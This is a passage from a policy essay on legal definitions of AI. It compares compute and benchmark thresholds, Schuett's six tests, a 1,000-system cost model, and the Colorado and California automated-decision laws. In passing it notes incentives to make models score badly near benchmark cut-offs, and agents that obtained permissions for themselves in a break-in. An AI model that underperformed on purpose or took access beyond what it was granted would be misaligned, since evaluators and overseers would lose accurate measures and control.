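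Heim and Koessler's narrower claim has held up better, since compute is still the only one of these measures available before a model exists to test. *Beyond Training* criticises the thresholds for ignoring use but calls them a useful "pre-screen" for models that may be highly capable. False alarms do little harm unless they keep a model off the market, and the Commission can designate models that the thresholds miss.

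The filter also depends on honest reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that regulators rely on the companies' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores could reveal a figure that was wrong by a factor of ten, but not one that a company had lowered from 1.2 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^24.

Some proposals would classify models by test results instead of training compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition would cover efficient and distilled models regardless of their training compute, and its threshold would rise automatically as the best models improve. It would also stop covering a model that fell more than a year behind, even if the model could still be used to attack unpatched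 software.

Another study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes identifying the AI Act's "high-impact capabilities" by reducing many benchmark scores to a few underlying measures. Both approaches need a trained model to test, and both give a company near the cut-off a reason to make its model score badly. Burden and colleagues recommend controlled testing conditions to prevent this. A regulator could use compute to decide which models to test during development, and use the test results to decide which duties apply. For hacking or biology, it would need tests of those particular abilities, since an average over general benchmarks can hide them.

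## Legal and theoretical arguments about what a definition should depend on

A category can closely match the systems that pose a danger and still be a poor basis for law if officials cannot tell which systems belong to it. Legal scholars have therefore asked what a definition needs besides a link to risk, and whether a law about AI needs to define AI at all.

### Six tests for a legal definition

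Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, drew up six requirements, mostly from general principles of European and American law. A legal definition should:

- leave out cases the law has no reason to cover
- include the cases it should cover
- be precise, so that it is clear whether a given case falls under it
- be understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge
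- be practicable, so that officials can apply it with little effort and ordinary information
- be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress

Schuett found that existing definitions of AI clearly passed only the last test. For example, a definition based on achieving goals covers harmless game-playing programs. Read strictly, it also excludes a self-driving car that fails to achieve its goals because it can't reliably recognise pedestrians. Schuett admits that these judgements are subjective. Although courts regularly work with vague words, Schuett argues that "AI" is unusually vague, and that leaving the problem to judges only changes who has to solve it.

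The table applies the six tests to three popular ways of classifying AI, using the cases and trials described earlier.

| Test | Narrow or general | Reactive or learning | Level of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out harmless cases | No: a weak chatbot on a phone is general | No: a spam filter learns | No: a program that checks servers works alone |
| Includes dangerous cases | No: some biology models are narrow | No: Robodebt learned nothing | No: a closely supervised agent can handle reactive chemicals |
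| Precise | No agreed number of tasks | Unclear whether learning before release counts | Fairly clear for cars, less so for agents |
| Understandable | Mostly | Mostly, though accounts of the types differ | Mostly, though rival scales conflict |
| Practicable | Only with tests or a proxy | Only with the developer's records | Hard when users choose the settings |
| Flexible | Yes | Doubtful, because chatbot memory blurs the line | Yes |

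All three fail the first two tests if the law's aim is to reduce harm in general, because none of them depends on what people use a system for. A narrower aim can change the result. For example, the levels of driving automation work well in the proposed rule on brake pedals.

Schuett would have laws name the technique, application or capability that causes a particular risk instead of using the term "AI". Schuett thinks applications are best at excluding harmless cases, but none of the three covers every dangerous system by itself. Schuett therefore recommends combining them, for example in a law on facial recognition systems used by police and built with supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples.

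Schuett also doubted that anyone could define generality precisely enough for a law on AGI, and suggested naming specific abilities instead, such as a system's ability to keep improving its own performance. But the EU later put "significant generality" into the AI Act and relied on training compute to make the term workable.

The case for including technique in the definition is weaker. Schuett wrote that a recruitment system based on simple statistics would not pose the same risks as one based on supervised learning. But *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (O'Shaughnessy, 2022) gives a counterexample. After Britain cancelled its school exams in 2020, regulators used an algorithm to derive grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. The statistical methods were decades old, but they raised the same concerns about bias as complex systems do, and senior civil servants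 resigned after protests from students and parents.

### The properties that make a system risky

Schuett cites a 2019 survey by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues that covers a system's internal workings, its operator's ability to intervene and its effects on its surroundings. Scholars and regulators have emphasised five properties in particular, and officials can observe some of them before release:

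- **Stakes and reversibility.** Schuett contrasts an assistant that reminds people of birthdays with one that can buy things. Officials can judge the stakes early if a product has one stated use, but the users of a general-purpose model choose its uses later.
- **Scale of use.** Automation lets an organisation repeat a harmful decision faster and more often. A developer can forecast the number of users before release but cannot observe it.
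- **Access to tools and infrastructure.** A developer can list the permissions it grants. It cannot list those that customers will add or, as in the Hugging Face break-in, those that agents will obtain for themselves.
- **Dangerous abilities.** Testers can measure these once a model exists, although they may miss some. Before training, regulators have only proxies such as planned compute.
- **How far people can check the result.** O'Shaughnessy points out that nobody can reduce the logic of many complex systems to a simple explanation. A trial before release can show whether reviewers catch planted errors, but not how carefully they will look after a year of routine approvals.

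A classification made before release must therefore rest mainly on the stated use, the permissions and the test results. Officials need to be able to revise it when they learn how many people use the system and for what.

### A hypothetical example of 1,000 systems

Suppose a country has 1,000 automated systems, of which 100 are dangerous. Its legislature could regulate systems that score highly on tests of general ability, or systems that people use for high-stakes decisions about jobs, loans, benefits or medical care.

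| Group | Dangerous | Harmless | A dangerous example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ability and high-stakes use | 30 | 20 | A chatbot that recommends hospital treatment |
| High ability only | 20 | 130 | A coding agent that can break into networks |
| High-stakes use only | 40 | 110 | A fixed rule that miscalculates benefit debts |
| Neither | 10 | 640 | A simple refinery controller |

The legislature can use either category alone or combine them in two ways.

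| The law covers | Dangerous systems missed | Harmless systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| High ability | 50 | 150 |
| High-stakes use | 30 | 130 |
| Only systems with both | 70 | 20 |
| Systems with either | 10 | 260 |

A definition based on use does better here than one based on ability only because of the numbers chosen. With more hacking agents and fewer faulty benefit rules, the result could be reversed. The effect of combining the categories doesn't depend on the numbers, however. A law that requires both will miss at least as many dangerous systems as a law that requires only one, and a law that accepts either will cover at least as many harmless ones. Schuett's facial recognition example requires every element, so it reduces over-inclusion at the risk of missing more dangerous systems.

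The best choice depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If missing a dangerous system is *k* times as costly as covering a harmless one, the total cost is

*k* × (dangerous systems missed) + (harmless systems covered).

Requiring both is best when *k* is below 2.75, use alone is best between 2.75 and 6.5, and accepting either is best above 6.5. A broad law therefore makes sense if its duties are light, because light duties make *k* high. Requiring approval before products are released makes *k* lower.

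### Human-based and capability-based definitions

O'Shaughnessy compares two kinds of definition. Human-based definitions refer to human intelligence, as in a Pentagon strategy that describes AI as machines performing tasks that "normally require human intelligence". Capability-based definitions list technical functions, such as making predictions or recommendations, rather than dangerous abilities such as hacking.

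The best argument for human-based definitions is that they still apply when technology changes and leave room to consider how a system affects people. Capability-based definitions are more precise, which helps companies know their duties, but they become outdated faster, as the OECD's 2019 definition did when generative AI spread.

O'Shaughnessy would often have a legislature pass a broad, human-based definition and regulators write precise ones for particular problems and update them. In their handbook, Cavello and colleagues warn that this has become harder for the US Congress since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, which ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress can still authorise an agency to define a term, but it must now do so expressly in the statute rather than rely on vague wording. The handbook's conclusion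 that Congress can no longer give agencies this job therefore goes too far.

O'Shaughnessy also recommends that regulators default to a broad scope and narrow it only to make enforcement feasible or to target harms unique to complex systems. People may overlook the harm done by simple algorithms because the mathematics looks objective. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson also argued for a broad definition in 2022, during the negotiations over the AI Act.

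A broad definition can also stall a project. In 2017 New York City created a task force on its use of automated decision systems. A city agency objected that the proposed definition might include formulas in spreadsheets. By the end of its 18-month term, the task force had narrowed its aim from examining how the city used such systems to defining which ones needed oversight.

### Laws on automated decisions

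Ron Wyden and other members of Congress instead wrote the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 to cover any "computational process" that makes a decision or helps a person make one, if it affects consumers. A 2022 version covered any system, software or process whose computed result "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". Congress has passed neither, but the sponsors reintroduced the bill in June 2025.

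Critics often object that such a definition would cover a spreadsheet. In the handbook, B Cavello accepts and defends this because people can use a spreadsheet to make consequential decisions. The 2022 bill used other terms to narrow its reach. It applied to "critical decisions" in areas such as employment, housing and healthcare, and excluded web hosting, data storage and other infrastructure that does not influence the outcome.

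Colorado has moved from regulating AI systems to regulating automated decisions. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026. The bill replaces the 2024 AI law, which never took effect. The new law applies from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it.

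The definition in Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output "used to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. It does not use the word "infers", so a bank's credit score can qualify whether the bank's staff or a computer chose the cut-off points. The definition thus avoids the European dispute over logistic regression.

The main duties apply when an output "materially influences" a consequential decision in one of seven areas, including jobs, lending and public benefits. The organisation must tell people that it uses the technology. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain what part the technology played. The person can also correct wrong data and ask for a human review, as far as is commercially reasonable.

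California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's law but cover fewer systems. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules cover a technology only if it is used to "substantially replace" human decision-making. Suppose a program ranks job applicants, and a recruiter reads the ranking, studies the applications and makes the decision. If the recruiter understands the ranking and has the authority to reject it, California's rules do not apply. Colorado's law can still apply if the ranking affected who got the job.

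Companies could avoid a rule like California's by overstating how much their staff contribute. In the handbook, Ben Winters made a similar criticism of the 2019 bill. Colorado has addressed this in rules its attorney general adopted on 19 November. Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the state presumes a score influenced a hiring decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this with evidence about what else the recruiter considered.

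The US Chamber of Commerce objected to an earlier draft of the presumption in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), arguing that a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the software, so agreement does not prove influence. That is true, but the applicant cannot see how the recruiter reached the decision, while the employer can keep records of it, which is a good reason to give the employer the burden of proof.

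Laws on automated decisions cover the kind of harm that Robodebt caused much better than definitions of AI do. But these laws offer little protection against the dangers that concern frontier regulators, because an agent that breaks into a computer network is not making a decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan.

### Rules for large companies

A legislature can also use size to define whom it regulates. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have covered companies above certain levels of revenue or data processing. Cavello thinks this makes sense because the bill was a response to the speed and scale of automation, and large companies usually affect more people. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly has special rules for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

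For frontier AI, a rule for large developers also lets regulators examine a company's security and testing practices before its next model exists, and they do not have to reclassify the company each time it releases a model. California, New York and Illinois already focus their frontier laws on large developers.

A business's size is a reasonable guide to how many people its decisions affect, but a poor guide to how seriously they affect each person. California's automated decision rules apply only to businesses that have more than roughly $28 million in annual revenue, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing that information. A small landlord below all three thresholds can reject a family as easily as a large one can. Colorado's new law has no size threshold and also covers non-profit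 organisations.

Legislators can partly solve this by placing duties on the supplier. If hundreds of small landlords buy the same screening score, rules for the company that sells it can protect all of their applicants. The 2022 bill had separate size criteria for companies that sell such tools. But supplier rules don't help when a small organisation writes its own software.

### Laws that do not define AI

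The online edition of the handbook, by Garcia, Tursman and colleagues, ends with Nicholas Garcia's essay *When Not to Define AI* (2026). Garcia argues that discrimination, unsafe products and invasions of privacy all existed before modern AI, so a law can often regulate the harm or the conduct directly. New York did this for intimate deepfakes. As MultiState explains, the state added images "created or altered by digitization" to an existing law on sharing intimate images without defining AI.

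Garcia also warns that definitions can favour the technology legislators know best. Legislators wrote early American telecommunications law for telephone calls over dedicated circuits, so lawyers struggled to classify networks that send data in packets. Early internet copyright law was written on the assumption that a central company could remove infringing material, which suited large platforms better than networks in which users exchange files directly.

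Drafters often rely on companion terms such as "deployer" and "consequential decision" to determine who has which duties. Garcia suggests that these terms may sometimes be enough without a definition of AI, and the difficulty of defining AI is evidence for this view.

A definition based on harmful conduct works best when the law can describe the harm and a remedy can still help afterwards. A person who is wrongly refused a loan can appeal and apply again. It works less well for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, because the law needs to apply before anyone has done so. A rule that requires testing before release has to specify which models need the tests, and a definition based on harmful conduct cannot do that. Garcia accepts that many laws need a definition of AI.

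### When a broad definition is only a gate

Defenders of broad AI definitions have a strong reply to most of these criticisms. They can argue that the definition only sets which systems the law covers, and that risk tiers determine which of those systems are subject to serious duties. Counting a spam filter as AI then matters little, because the law imposes almost no requirements on it.

A later version of Schuett's paper supports this reading of the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Schuett called the proposal's term "AI" an "empty shell" because the lists of techniques and high-risk uses determined what the law covered. Bezerra and colleagues worry that definitions this broad affect ordinary work in mathematics, statistics and engineering. The objection is serious if being covered is expensive, but much less so if the law imposes no duties on most covered systems.

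The reply works only if the gate admits every system the tiers are supposed to catch, because a system has to pass the gate before its tier matters. In the example of 1,000 systems, a gate open to all software would leave 30 dangerous systems uncovered, the same number as the use category alone. A gate open only to systems with high ability would leave 70 uncovered, whatever uses the legislature listed.

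The final AI Act defines AI more narrowly than the 2021 proposal in one important respect. It excludes systems whose rules people wrote in full, almost certainly including Robodebt. The reply therefore holds for a spam filter but not for a crude rule used to wrongly demand money from people on benefits.

Laws on automated decisions can exclude harmful systems too. In its comments on the Colorado rules, the Chamber of Commerce asked the state to confirm that the law does not cover "if-then" cut-offs and other fixed criteria, because such tools have no discretion. The best argument for this exclusion is that people chose the rule and can answer for it, but anyone rejected under the rule still needs to know why they were rejected and whether the data used was right. Robodebt's averaging rule had no discretion either, and this contributed to the harm it caused.

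The Colorado statute has no general exception for fixed rules, but some of its specific exceptions are wide:

- It excludes spreadsheets that require human analysis and don't use machine learning or language models, even if a wrong formula leads staff to refuse someone benefits. California excludes spreadsheets only if they do not replace human decision-making, which is a better test because it concerns the spreadsheet's role.
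- It excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention". A court could read this narrowly, but it might exempt a system like the Dutch childcare benefits score.
- It places duties on a "person doing business in Colorado", which may not include a state agency, although public benefits are one of the areas the law covers.

EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* also criticises the law for exempting many of the organisations most likely to use automated decisions. The main definition is broad, but it does not help people affected by an exempt system.

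Supporters of a narrower definition of AI can point out that privacy, discrimination and administrative law still apply to the systems it excludes. But Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for years even though its debts were unlawful under existing law. Duties to test the rule for calculating debts and check its results before sending out notices could have protected people much earlier.
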